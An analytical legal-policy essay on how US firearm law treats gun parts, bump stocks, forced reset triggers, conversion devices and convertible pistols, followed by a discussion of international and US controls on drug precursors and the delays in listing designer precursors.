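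Souter's test has little basis in the Act's text. Scalia and White both objected that the Act does not mention whether parts have another use. Halbrook replies to White that the Act does not mention parts that can be "readily assembled" into a short-barrelled rifle either. The test is also fairly easy to satisfy. A seller can turn Stevens's illegal box into something like the Contender kit by adding a long barrel, and one justice asked at the hearing why a fourth part should make the other three lawful. The best answer is that many buyers want the long rifle, and a rule that ignored the long barrel would punish them too.

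### What the NFA provides for other weapons

Scalia's comparison with other weapons was a strong one, because Congress had dealt with parts in three different ways.

| Weapon | Unassembled parts | Relevance of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | A complete set counts if a person possesses or controls it | None, if the parts can make a machine gun |
| Silencer | A set counts, and so can a single part | Someone must have designed and intended the set for making a silencer; a single part must have no other intended use |
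| Destructive device, such as a bomb | A set counts | Someone must have designed or intended it for that purpose |
| Short-barrelled rifle | The definition does not mention parts | Under Souter's test, a lawful use for the parts can take them outside the Act |

At the hearing, Halbrook explained that purpose matters for destructive devices because most homes contain ordinary goods that someone could turn into a crude bomb. A clause based only on capability would make almost every householder an offender. Machine-gun parts have fewer innocent uses, so Congress could use a harsher rule for them. The silencer clause covers any part "intended only for use" in making a silencer, which is close to the test that Souter had to infer for rifles.

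The government's lawyer said the words missing from the rifle definition had no significance, because Congress had rewritten the machine-gun definition in 1968 and left the older rifle definition alone. In *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument about missing words.

### Parts in different places or different hands

The machine-gun clause, as published on the US government's govinfo site, covers "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" if the parts are "in the possession or under the control of a person". Souter considered this broader than his rule for rifles because machine-gun parts "need not even be in any particular proximity to each other".

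The word "control" covers *constructive possession*, which means having the power and intent to control something, even when it is somewhere else. Someone who keeps half the parts at home and the rest in a rented locker therefore possesses the complete set. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned to assemble the parts, but under *Staples*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision, they must prove that the person knew of the features that made the set a machine gun.

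The same words make it harder to prosecute a group. Three friends who each keep a third of the parts at home are probably not covered by the clause, like the two friends with one engine each. If they move the parts to one locker and all have keys, each friend probably controls everything in it.

A prosecutor could also charge the three with conspiracy, but would have to prove that they had agreed to commit a crime. The prosecutor could instead cite the Dictionary Act, a general federal law under which singular words such as "a person" normally include several people. Read literally, that rule would treat parts owned by three strangers as one machine gun, so a court would surely require some shared control or plan. The strangers pose little danger until someone collects the parts, and that person then holds the whole set. The more serious gap in the law is that a group could work together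 without leaving evidence of it.

### How ATF and the courts have applied the test

ATF (2011) turned Souter's two clear cases into a formal ruling. Unassembled parts count as a short-barrelled rifle when they are "in close proximity" and either have no other useful purpose or can convert a complete weapon into a short-barrelled rifle. Examples include a pistol with an attachable stock and a long rifle with an attachable short barrel. Owners of kits like the Contender's may switch between pistol and long rifle as often as they like. But they may not shorten a gun first assembled as a rifle into a pistol without registering it, so two guns that look the same can differ in legal status because of their history.

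The fullest discussion by a lower court is the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Jason Christopher Kent* (1999). Police found an AR-15 rifle with a lawful long barrel in Kent's small apartment, along with a separate upper section that had a 14-inch barrel. Swapping the short section onto the rifle took about 30 seconds. Kent testified that he wanted it only for spare parts. The court upheld his conviction because the section was intact, with a sling and a working scope, and he had no other gun on which he could lawfully use it.

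The judges complained that *Thompson/Center* "raises more questions than it answers", but thought Kent's parts matched Souter's second category. They also relied on older cases, including *Zeidman*, in which a pistol and its stock lay in different drawers of the same dresser. *Kent* gives little support to Halbrook's earlier view that Souter's opinion cast doubt on prosecutions for constructive possession, since the record did not even establish where in the apartment the two sections were.

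The reasoning in *Kent* is weaker where it relies on a phrase in the Act's definition of a rifle, which covers a weapon that someone may "readily restore" to firing condition. "Restore" suggests that the weapon existed before, but there was no direct evidence that Kent had ever assembled the short version.

The Eleventh Circuit again rejected the argument from the machine-gun clause in *United States v. Chester Wayne Santoro* (2007). Santoro had a pistol in a case with a detached stock, a screw and the wrench to fit it, and nothing suggested a lawful use for the combination. In the earlier *Owens* case, the defendant had one gun with both a 7-inch and a 19¾-inch barrel, so his parts closely resembled the Contender kit. The Eleventh Circuit avoided the hard question there because the jury had found that Owens actually assembled the short version.

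Sellers can respond to a test based on use by naming a second use. Courts have met this argument mostly in silencer cases, where the statute itself refers to intent. The gun maker Sig Sauer told ATF that one of its parts was not intended only for a silencer, because it also worked as a muzzle brake, which reduces recoil. ATF found that the part had features common to silencers but not to muzzle brakes. The First Circuit upheld ATF's decision in 2016 and accepted that the reduction in recoil was "merely an incidental consequence", as Courthouse News reported.

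The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Hatchet M. Speed* (2026) involved devices sold as "solvent traps", which catch fluid when someone cleans a gun. They cost $170 to $330 each, compared with $10 to $20 for an ordinary trap, and looked much like silencers inside. Speed argued that they would not work as silencers without further modification. The court upheld his conviction because the statute covers a device "for" silencing a gun, and "for" refers to the device's purpose, not whether it works yet. The jury could infer that purpose from the design, regardless of the paperwork. Speed had also told an undercover FBI employee how he planned to use the devices.

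Defendants still cite *Thompson/Center*, with limited success. Patrick Adamiak received a 20-year sentence for offences involving a machine gun and destructive devices. His lawyers argued in their *Application to the Hon. John Roberts for an Additional Extension of Time* (2026) that the items were non-functional relics that needed fabrication, "not mere assembly". The Fourth Circuit had found the evidence sufficient without discussing *Thompson/Center*, although it ordered the trial court to vacate one of two overlapping convictions. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026, according to its docket for *Patrick Tate Adamiak, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), so it did not rule on the fabrication argument.

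### An owner who sells the long barrel

Suppose a woman owns a Contender and its kit, and sells the 21-inch barrel because it is worn. She keeps the stock and the pistol with its 10-inch barrel. Before the sale, she could use the stock to make a lawful long rifle. Now she can use it only to make a short-barrelled rifle, and her parts match ATF's example of a pistol and an attachable stock.

It would be odd to say that she "made" a gun by getting rid of part of one. A prosecutor could avoid this by charging her with possessing an unregistered weapon, as in *Kent*. Her best defence is that she can order another long barrel, so the stock still has a lawful use. But if a court accepted that, the owner of almost any pistol and stock could use the same defence, provided some company sold a long barrel to fit. *Kent* doesn't settle the point, because the judges believed that no lawful combination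 was possible with any other part.

The rule of lenity should probably protect her for a while, since whether "use" includes parts she has yet to buy is at least as unclear as the question in *Thompson/Center*. Her position would get worse if years passed without her ordering a barrel. The sale itself could make a lawful collection illegal only under Souter's test. Under Scalia's approach she would be safe until she attached the stock, and under White's she would have been breaking the law before she sold anything.

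## Devices that turn pistols and rifles into machine guns

The machine-gun clause on scattered parts is the last item in a longer definition. The rest matters a great deal, because since 1986 federal law has barred private people from possessing machine guns, other than those lawfully registered before the ban. ATF quotes the current text in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). It covers:

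- any weapon that "by a single function of the trigger" automatically fires several shots, with no reloading by hand, and any weapon that is designed or "can be readily restored" to do so;
- the frame or receiver of such a weapon;
- any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun;
- any combination of parts "designed and intended" for that conversion;
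- any combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person possesses or controls them.

### What each clause covers

The definition's wording about the trigger separates automatic guns from semiautomatic ones. A semiautomatic gun reloads itself but fires one shot each time the shooter engages the trigger, while an automatic gun keeps firing. The definition doesn't specify a rate of fire.

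A gun can be "restored" to automatic fire only if it fired that way before, whereas the Gun Control Act covers weapons that someone may readily *convert* to fire. An ordinary semiautomatic pistol is therefore not a machine gun under federal law, even if a novice could convert it in minutes. This difference in wording supports the *VanDerStok* majority's answer to Thomas's worry about ordinary rifles.

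Like the Gun Control Act, the frame clause controls a key part, but the consequences are heavier because the law treats the bare frame of a machine gun as a machine gun.

Under the clauses on conversion, a single part counts as a machine gun only if it is meant "solely and exclusively" for conversion, so a spring that also fits an ordinary rifle doesn't count. Congress left that phrase out for combinations of parts, so someone who packs several ordinary parts together for conversion can be dealing in machine guns, even though each part has an innocent use.

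Under these clauses, a piece of metal or plastic that cannot fire anything is legally a machine gun. Small conversion devices, known as auto sears or "switches", let a semiautomatic gun fire repeatedly with a single pull of the trigger. ATF has classified auto sears as machine guns since a ruling in 1981. Giffords, a gun-control group, says the classification applies whether or not the device is installed in a gun. According to the Justice Department's *Commentary for Machinegun Conversion Device Model Legislation* (2025), a converted gun can fire up to 20 shots per second.

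A conversion device is easier to ban than an unfinished frame or the Contender's shoulder stock, both of which have lawful uses. A switch has no other use, so its owner cannot plausibly claim another purpose. Prosecutors also do not have to show constructive possession of a whole set of parts.

### Bump stocks and the 2018 rule

The harder cases involve accessories that produce nearly the same rate of fire in another way. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to help the shooter engage the trigger again quickly. ATF concluded more than ten times that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun, because the shooter still had to work the trigger for every shot.

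In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a festival crowd, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress proposed bills within days, including one against devices designed to "accelerate the rate of fire" of a semiautomatic rifle, but none became law.

ATF reversed its position in a 2018 rule that kept the words of the statute and added two sentences. One explained "automatically" and defined a single function of the trigger as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous motions". The other declared bump-stock-type devices to be machine guns. Owners who did not destroy their bump stocks or hand them in within 90 days risked prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned at the time that ATF's analysis was dubious and that only legislation would work.

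Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. The Fifth Circuit ruled for him. A majority of its judges thought the definition of a machine gun was at least ambiguous and applied the rule of lenity. The Supreme Court also ruled for him in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), but the six justices in the majority found the text clear enough that they didn't need lenity.

### Two readings of "a single function of the trigger"

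Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, defined the "function" of a trigger as the action by which it sets off the firing mechanism. On an ordinary rifle, that is the physical movement of the trigger needed to fire. Everyone agreed that a semiautomatic rifle without a bump stock fires once per movement. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to reset between shots, so Thomas reasoned that each shot comes from a separate function of the trigger. The bump stock only shortens the time between shots, and in his view that no more makes the rifle a machine gun than a shooter's "lightning-fast trigger finger" would.

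Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, focused on what the shooter does. The shooter pulls the trigger once, then holds the finger still and pushes the gun forward to keep the rifle firing. Verdict's *Why the Supreme Court's Decision in Garland v. Cargill* (2024) explains that she thought the gun's internal operation was irrelevant, because rifles with bump stocks and conventional machine guns both fire continuously after a single pull.

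The majority's best argument against this reading was that it would also cover ordinary semiautomatic rifles. A practised shooter can "bump fire" one by hand, without an accessory, by keeping the trigger finger still and applying steady forward pressure. If one pull followed by steady pressure is a single function of the trigger, that rifle is a machine gun too, yet ATF and the dissent both accepted that it is not.

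One possible answer is that the definition describes a *weapon* that shoots automatically, and a bump stock builds into the gun part of the skill a shooter needs to bump fire by hand. This answer is somewhat persuasive for the word "automatically", but less so for "single function of the trigger", because the trigger moves the same way in both cases.

The justices also disagreed about the meaning of "automatically". Thomas held that a machine gun must fire repeatedly through the trigger's function alone, whereas a bump stock needs the trigger "and then some", because the other hand must apply the right amount of forward pressure. He compared it with a pump-action shotgun, which ATF accepts is not automatic because the shooter has to keep working the pump. The dissent replied that a machine gun also needs continuing effort, since the shooter must hold the trigger down, and that if this doesn't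 count as extra input, pushing forward shouldn't either. Thomas answered that holding the trigger down is what makes it function, while pushing on the front of the gun is a separate action.

ATF's last argument relied on the presumption that Congress does not pass laws that people can easily evade. The dissent warned that the majority had made this law "readily evadable". Thomas replied that the presumption applies to readings that make a law useless, and this law still covers every traditional machine gun. He wrote that Congress could have defined machine guns by rate of fire but defined them by the function of the trigger instead.

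Justice Alito joined the majority, but he had little doubt that the Congress that passed the law would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. In his concurrence, he conceded that a functional definition can miss its purpose when it describes the mechanism that created the danger when the law was written. He thought the remedy was for Congress to amend the law.

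ATF's history helped it in *VanDerStok* but counted against it here, because the agency had spent almost a decade telling people that bump stocks were lawful. An agency that has approved a product will find it hard to persuade judges that the statute always banned it.

### The old text returns

In May 2026, ATF removed both 2018 sentences from its regulations. Its main definitions again follow the statute, and the agency will rely on case law to interpret "automatically" and "single function of the trigger".

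In 2026, ATF kept one change from the 2018 rule, which concerned a separate definition under the Arms Export Control Act. That definition had covered only complete guns that fire fully automatically "by a single pull of the trigger". The 2018 rule replaced this with the statute's wording and added frames, conversion parts and combinations of parts, so the definition is still broader than it was before the Las Vegas shooting.

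*Cargill* did not decide the status of mechanical bump stocks, which supply some of the forward pressure that the shooter's other hand supplies with the ordinary kind. The 2018 sentence covered both kinds, but it is gone, so ATF and the courts will have to classify mechanical ones under the statute alone. The argument that the shooter must keep up forward pressure is weaker for mechanical bump stocks, but the argument that each shot requires a separate movement of the trigger still applies.

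The 2026 notice also includes a rare figure on how owners responded to an accessory ban. After the 2018 rule, people turned in about 965 bump stocks, less than 2% of the 62,084 that ATF had estimated were produced each year. Owners could also comply by destroying their bump stocks, and nobody counted those, so 965 is the minimum number that owners gave up. Still, the figure is little evidence that the rule removed most existing bump stocks from private hands. The rule probably had a larger effect on sales. ATF now expects sales worth at least $20 million a year and lists them as a benefit of the repeal.

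### Forced reset triggers

A *forced reset trigger* pushes the trigger back to its starting position after each shot, so a shooter who keeps pressing can fire again very quickly. ATF had regulated these products as machine guns, arguing that the shooter makes one continuous effort and the device does the rest. The dissent in *Cargill* took a similar view of bump stocks. Under the majority's reading, the maker has a straightforward argument that the device is not a machine gun, because the trigger moves separately for every shot. The government can still try to distinguish forced reset triggers from bump stocks on the ground that they need no push from the other hand, but that difference is relevant only to the part of *Cargill* about "automatically".

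In May 2025 the Justice Department settled its litigation with a leading maker of forced-reset triggers. The company agreed not to design these triggers for pistols, and the government agreed to stop treating the company's rifle triggers as machine guns. This agreement with one company distinguishes between pistols and rifles, which the statute's definition of a machine gun does not do.

ATF also agreed to return triggers it had seized. California and other states sued because some of them ban the devices under state law. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California* (2026) announced in April that ATF would not return thousands of triggers to states that prohibit them. Owning the same trigger can now be legal in one state and a crime in the next, with no change in the federal statute.

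### State definitions by effect and by rate of fire

Giffords counts 28 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have their own bans on conversion devices. The Justice Department counted at least 23 in January 2025. The other five are Florida and Ohio, which its list omitted, and New Mexico, Oregon and Tennessee, which passed laws later that year. A state ban lets local police and prosecutors bring cases themselves. It also stays in place if the federal government narrows its own rules, as it has since 2024.

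Giffords sorts the 28 states into three groups. Ten follow the federal wording, including "solely and exclusively". Five cover a part designed for conversion even if it has another purpose. The other thirteen leave conversion devices out of their machine-gun definitions and ban them separately, sometimes along with bump stocks.

The Justice Department also lists five states with the broader wording, but only North Carolina, Rhode Island and South Carolina are on both lists. Giffords adds Colorado and Iowa, while the Department adds Connecticut and Illinois. If specialists disagree about which statutes go beyond the federal text, a seller without a lawyer could easily misread them. The Department's model law copies the federal wording, though it does not endorse any version. Giffords recommends dropping "solely and exclusively", which would stop sellers from escaping the law by naming a second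 use for a part.

Some states define the device by its effect. Rhode Island's law refers to a device that, attached to a semiautomatic weapon, "allows full-automatic fire", by whatever method. A court still has to decide what "full-automatic" means, and a defendant would certainly cite *Cargill*. Florida's statute depends less on how the trigger works, because it covers devices that raise a gun's rate of fire above what a person could achieve without one.

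The table applies one phrase from each law and ignores any other bans in the two states.

| Item | Federal text after *Cargill* | Rhode Island: full-automatic fire | Florida: rate of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion device | Machine gun | Covered | Covered |
| Non-mechanical bump stock | Not a machine gun | Depends on "full-automatic" | Covered |
| Forced reset trigger | Disputed | Depends on "full-automatic" | Probably covered |
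| Ordinary rifle fired quickly by hand | Not a machine gun | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ordinary pistol that is easy to convert | Not a machine gun | Not covered | Not covered |

A semiautomatic gun's rate of fire depends on who is shooting it, unlike the kilowatts in the engine example, which an official can measure whatever the mechanism. A limit on the *gun's* rounds per minute could therefore cover an ordinary rifle in expert hands. Florida's law avoids this by regulating the *device* and comparing it with an unaided person, but the comparison needs a standard shooter, because an average owner and a competition champion would give very different limits.

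A ban on any device that increases the rate of fire would be simpler to apply but much too broad, since it might cover a lighter trigger that lets a target shooter fire slightly faster. The mechanism test in federal law did not cover bump stocks, but its application to ordinary rifles is clear, which matters when a mistake can send someone to prison. A legislature that prefers an effect test can reduce the risk of banning too much by setting a high threshold and adding a list of named devices to settle the common cases.

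### Why a complete ban on devices was not enough

Switches were illegal throughout 2017 to 2021, when ATF recovered nearly 5,500 of them, so a gap in the legal definition does not explain their spread. Giffords notes that the number recovered rose sharply over those years. Better recognition by police may explain part of the increase, as with the tracing figures for ghost guns, but the rise is too large and too widely reported by police forces for that to be the whole explanation.

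The supply of these devices is hard to control because they are small and cheap, and people can smuggle them in or make them on a 3D printer. An ATF investigation in 2019 found nearly 4,000 orders placed with a single foreign exporter. A ban on a key part works well when a few licensed companies make the part, but much less well when anyone with a printer can, because regulators then have no manufacturer to license or inspect.

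Some officials have therefore focused on the pistols that accept the devices. Identifiable companies make these pistols and licensed dealers sell them to the public, so a rule about the pistols can apply to those businesses. Many of the devices fit pistols made by the Austrian company Glock, or copies of its design.

One approach is to sue the maker. Chicago sued Glock, arguing that the company's pistols are so easy to turn into machine guns that continuing to sell them endangers the public. Glock answered that a federal statute shields gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their products. According to En Bloc Press' *Sunsets and Switches*, a Cook County judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2025. Curtis reported in *Delaware sues Glock over handguns that can be converted into machine guns* that Delaware brought its own suit in October 2026, accusing the company of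 knowingly selling handguns that people can easily convert.

The federal protection from lawsuits has exceptions, and the court's refusal to dismiss Chicago's suit only allows the city to try to prove its claim. A suit can also take years to change the product, while legislation can change what dealers may sell from a fixed date.

### California's law on convertible pistols

California took that approach in Assembly Bill 1127, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law defines a "machinegun-convertible pistol" as a semiautomatic pistol that has a "cruciform trigger bar", an internal part of Glock-pattern guns, and can be readily converted by hand or with common household tools. Licensed dealers may not sell or transfer such a pistol, with some exceptions.

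This definition combines a named part with a readily-convertible test. ATF's 2022 rule applied such a test to unfinished guns, while California applies it to finished, working pistols. The statute refers to a regulation for the definition of household tools. Naming a part makes the law more definite, because a dealer can check whether a pistol has it, but also narrower. The definition would not cover an easily convertible pistol built some other way, just as the federal definition did not cover bump stocks.

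Besides restricting dealers, the bill widens the "reasonable controls" that gun companies must have in place, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis for California's state senators. These now include steps to prevent people from installing and using pistol converters. The law also gives manufacturers an incentive to redesign their pistols. California keeps a roster of handguns that dealers may sell, and the text of *AB 1127* makes special provision for a listed pistol whose maker changes only the features that made it convertible.

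The sales ban took effect on 1 July 2026, and the federal Justice Department sued in Los Angeles the same day to stop it. The suit also challenges the state's handgun roster, according to *DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns* (2026). By 10 July a judge had refused to halt the law (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026). Gun-rights groups had dropped an earlier challenge. The law remains in force while the federal case continues.

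New York, Connecticut and Maryland have since passed similar laws, according to Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect* (2026). Gabriel, one of the bill's two authors, presents the bill as a way to make manufacturers fix a design flaw, and cites a 2022 shooting near the state capitol that killed six people and involved a converted gun.

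### Common guns and uncommon misuse

Opponents reply that these laws ban some of the most widely owned handguns in the country because a small number of criminals convert them. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the firearm industry's trade association, called Connecticut's law a ban on the best-selling pistols for self-defence (The Shooting Wire, *NSSF Will Challenge Connecticut's Unconstitutional Ban on Popular Striker-Fired Handguns*, 2026). Conversion is already a serious crime, so opponents argue that the new laws burden only people who were already obeying the law.

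Glock and other companies sued Maryland in November 2026 over its ban on "machine gun convertible" pistols. The Baltimore Focal's *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026) reports their argument that the Second Amendment protects weapons "in common use at the time, full stop", and that Americans overwhelmingly choose this design.

Supporters answer that the laws cover one design and leave buyers many other pistols. Maryland lets owners keep the Glocks they have and exempts police officers and members of the military. A maker can also resume sales by changing the design. Everytown, the gun-control group, stresses the harm from converted pistols, which can fire hundreds of rounds a minute.

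The reply is reasonable as policy if the substitutes are as good and as cheap, but it is less certain to succeed as a constitutional argument. In *Heller* the Supreme Court held that a handgun ban wasn't justified by people's freedom to own rifles, which helps Glock. But that ban covered all handguns, including those kept at home, whereas these laws stop dealers from selling one type. The outcome may depend on whether judges treat "handguns" or "handguns with this trigger part" as the class in common use, which *Heller* doesn't settle.

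Early rulings differ. On 30 September 2026 Judge Kari Dooley blocked enforcement of Connecticut's ban, which applied only to newly made pistols. She wrote that the state had not explained why a pistol made that day needed no regulation while an identical one made 24 hours later was dangerous enough to restrict (quoted in Hutchison, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, 2026). In October Judge Richard Bennett declined to block Maryland's law, which bans sales from 1 January 2027. Neither decision is final, and Bennett's refusal to block Maryland's law is not a ruling that it is valid.

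Legislators often exempt existing goods to spare owners and dealers, which makes a law fairer and easier to pass, but Dooley's objection treats the exemption here as evidence that the state did not really consider the pistols dangerous. A state could reply that it wants to limit how many more convertible pistols enter circulation, which requires a starting date. That would explain the date, but the state would still have to meet *Bruen*'s historical test.

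Glock has a vagueness claim in Connecticut too, arguing that "readily converted" should not cover its pistols and that the law is too vague if it does. According to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*, the company says it asked state officials whether particular models were illegal and got no clear answer. A state that copies the readily-convertible test without a classification procedure like ATF's loses one of the better defences of that test, which Sotomayor used in *VanDerStok*.

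Shadow Systems, another maker that joined the Maryland suit, says California's law cost it 11% of its business, or nearly $3.8 million in annual revenue. The figure comes from a litigant, but it suggests that the law constrains sellers. It doesn't show that fewer people are converting pistols.

Five months is too short to detect that in crime data. The millions of Glock-pattern pistols already in private hands still accept the same devices, so any early effect should appear among recently sold guns. Police could compare the ages of converted pistols recovered in California and in states without such a law. If the sales ban works, the average age of those recovered in California should rise steadily.

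## Chemicals used to make illegal drugs

Since the 1980s governments have tried to control *precursors*, the chemicals used to make drugs. Chemists can often make the same drug from different starting materials, so drug makers have repeatedly switched to chemicals that were not yet controlled. Drugs have no equivalent of the frame, which every gun has and a gun law can control.

Many precursors also have lawful uses. Companies in the EU lawfully use about 10.6 million tonnes of them a year to make products such as medicines, batteries, fertilisers and dyes, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Bans would stop much of this use, so most precursor laws are licensing and reporting rules.

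### How the 1988 convention works

The main treaty is the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances of 1988, which has 191 states and the EU as parties. Article 12 covers precursors. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent members, monitors how governments apply it.

Article 12 relies on two lists, Table I and the less strict Table II. Together they held 51 chemicals at the end of 2024, according to the INCB's *Precursors* (2025). Any party, or the INCB itself, can propose an addition. The INCB then assesses whether drug makers use the chemical frequently and whether the harm warrants international action. It also considers the chemical's lawful uses and how easily makers could switch to something else. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 member states, then decides by a two-thirds majority. A listing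 takes effect 180 days after the UN Secretary-General notifies governments. The listings the Commission approved on 19 March 2024 took effect on 3 December, 259 days later.

Governments must monitor trade in chemicals on either table and provide for seizures. Manufacturers, traders and retailers must report suspicious orders. The INCB defines these as questionable, dishonest or unusual orders that give reason to believe the chemical will go to an illegal drug maker. Under such a rule, the engine dealer who hears a buyer describe her project would have to report the order.

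For Table I chemicals, an importing country can also ask for *pre-export notices*. The exporting country must then report the sender, recipient, chemical and quantity before the goods leave. Governments exchange these notices through an INCB website called PEN Online. Mishra reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that they used it to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025.

A notice helps only if someone reads it and can judge whether the order makes sense. According to the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), recipients have opened about 85% of the notices sent since 2006. Exporting countries can compare an order with the importing country's estimate of its annual needs, but some of these estimates are more than ten years old. In one case, an exporting country sent notices for 500 kg each of two listed chemicals going from Europe to Africa,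 but the INCB still suspects that traffickers were trying to obtain them.

Precursor law also has a version of the readily-convertible test. Under EU rules, a mixture counts as a listed chemical if someone could easily use or extract that chemical by readily applicable or economically viable means. At meetings in 2023 and 2024, national authorities disagreed about which mixtures the rule covers, so the same product may need a licence in one EU country but not in another.

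In the United States, Congress passed the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act in 1988 and tightened it in 1993, 1996 and 2000. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then regulated how shops sell cold medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. It became law in March 2006 as part of the renewal of the PATRIOT Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*. Shops must keep these medicines out of customers' reach, check identification and record each sale. A shop may sell one person no more than 3.6 grams of the ingredient a day, and nobody may buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. The monthly limit applies to the total of a buyer's small lawful purchases, much as the rule on coupled engines applies to their combined power. The monthly limit was hard to enforce at first because each shop kept its own logbook, but many states later linked the records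 electronically.

### From one methamphetamine precursor to the next

American methamphetamine makers once relied mainly on a chemical called P-2-P in American law and BMK in European law. The US government placed it under strict control in 1980, and makers turned to ephedrine, a decongestant. The 1988 act covered bulk ephedrine but exempted medicines, so makers bought ephedrine tablets. Congress removed the exemption for plain ephedrine tablets in 1993. Makers then switched to pseudoephedrine, another decongestant, and Congress tightened controls on it in 1996.

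By then, large producers in Mexico were supplying much of the American market. Mexico banned most pseudoephedrine medicines in 2008, and producers there returned to BMK. They could not easily buy it, so they made it from *pre-precursors*, the INCB's term for chemicals used to make precursors. Controlling pre-precursors costs industry more, because chemicals further back in the chain tend to have more lawful uses.

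European drug makers instead began using *designer precursors*, which the INCB defines as close chemical relatives of controlled precursors, made to get around the controls. Like conversion devices for pistols, they usually have no recognised lawful use, so banning them does little harm to legitimate trade. But a new conversion device is illegal under the federal definition as soon as someone makes it, whereas a new designer precursor stays legal under a list until officials discover it and add its name.

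### How long listing takes

The European Commission describes a succession of substitutes for BMK. Designer precursors first appeared around 2010. The EU listed the first BMK substitute, APAAN, in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. Another, APAA, emerged in 2018. Traffickers expected the EU to list APAA too and moved to a third, MAPA, before it did. The EU listed both APAA and MAPA in 2020, but by then traffickers were already preparing the next set of substitutes.

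The EU's drugs agency assessed nine more precursors in 2025 and later reported that the EU would control them from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). The four months before that date were a transition period for industry.

| Chemical | First sign of use | EU listing | UN listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAAN | About 2010 at the earliest | Late 2013 | 2014 |
| APAA | 2018 | 2020 | 2019 |
| MAPA | Between 2018 and 2020 | 2020 | 2020 |
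| BMK glycidic acid and its methyl ester | By 2020 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Nine precursors assessed by EUDA | By 2025 | September 2026 | Not listed together |

The EU's delay was therefore up to about three years for APAAN and about two for APAA. It was shorter for MAPA, but traffickers had also become quicker. The European Commission estimates that listing one chemical can easily take a year, because of public consultation, notice to trading partners and a two-month period in which EU governments and the European Parliament can object. The Commission could shorten some of these steps, but listing requires evidence about each chemical, so it will probably always take longer than it takes a chemist to come up with a new variant.

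The two chemicals in the fourth row remained widely available after the EU listed them in 2020, which the European Commission attributes to the lack of an international listing. In its 2024 figures, the INCB counted seizures of almost 56 tonnes of this acid and its esters, which are close chemical relatives.

Seizure figures broadly fit this account. EU countries seized 53 tonnes of designer precursors in 2013 and 7 tonnes in 2015. The figure rose to 70 tonnes in 2018, fell to 17 in 2021 and reached 131 in 2023, when designer precursors made up about 90% of the key precursors seized. The listings may explain only part of the two falls, because seizures also depend on how hard police look. Seizures of traditional precursors, many of which the EU had controlled for years, dropped even faster, from 37 tonnes in 2013 to 3 in 2014. The second fall began in 2019, before the EU's listings, though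 the UN listed APAA that year.

### Fentanyl after 2017

Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, has followed a similar course. UN members listed two fentanyl precursors in 2017, three more in 2022 and two more in 2024. The decisions came five and then two years apart, but the dates don't show when makers switched chemicals, so the lag between a switch and a listing could be shorter or longer than those gaps.

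China's ban on finished fentanyl also encouraged the trade in precursors, the chemicals used to make it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China. In 2019 China controlled finished fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and direct shipments almost stopped. Criminal groups in Mexico took over production, and Chinese companies were their main source of precursors.

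China finished listing the seven precursors in June 2025, about six months after the last two came under international control. In November 2025 it also restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America. Restricting exports only to certain destinations spares most lawful trade, but it gives traffickers a reason to ship through a third country. The US State Department complained in March 2025 that China had often not acted against companies selling unlisted precursors.

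### Listing a family at once

In March 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs tried a different method for designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs. Along with the two fentanyl precursors, it added 16 chemicals from two families to Table I. These were BMK methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters, and seven esters of a related acid. Table I lists the esters in footnotes to their parent acids.

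Nobody had ever detected most of these esters. The European Commission acknowledges that, strictly speaking, they did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use in illegal drug making, yet every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to list them. The vote was easy because the 16 chemicals have no known lawful use and no regular trade. The same reading of Article 12 would be much harder to defend for a chemical family that included an ordinary industrial chemical, since the evidence requirement protects companies from losing a useful product because of a guess.

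The 2024 decision is also narrower than class-wide control. It names 16 chemicals, so a relative missing from the footnotes is still unlisted. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and, since September 2024, China have extended controls to families or derivatives of listed precursors. The drafters of such rules have to make sure that the description of a family doesn't cover useful substances.

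Family listing removes the trafficker's legal defence, but officials still have to find and recognise the chemical. New designer precursors often lack a standard name, a registry number and a customs code. The 18 chemicals added in 2024 will not have their own international customs codes until 2028. Police use handheld scanners that compare a sample with a stored library, but these are little help if the chemical isn't in the library. In an EU consultation, 38 of 53 respondents called identifying substances a major or moderate problem, and some companies reported that the spread of designer precursors had made research on new chemicals harder and more expensive.

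### Watching chemicals that no treaty lists

Most chemicals found in illegal drug making are not listed in the treaty's tables. In the year to November 2024, governments used an INCB reporting system to share information about more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, and only 18 of the chemicals were under international control.

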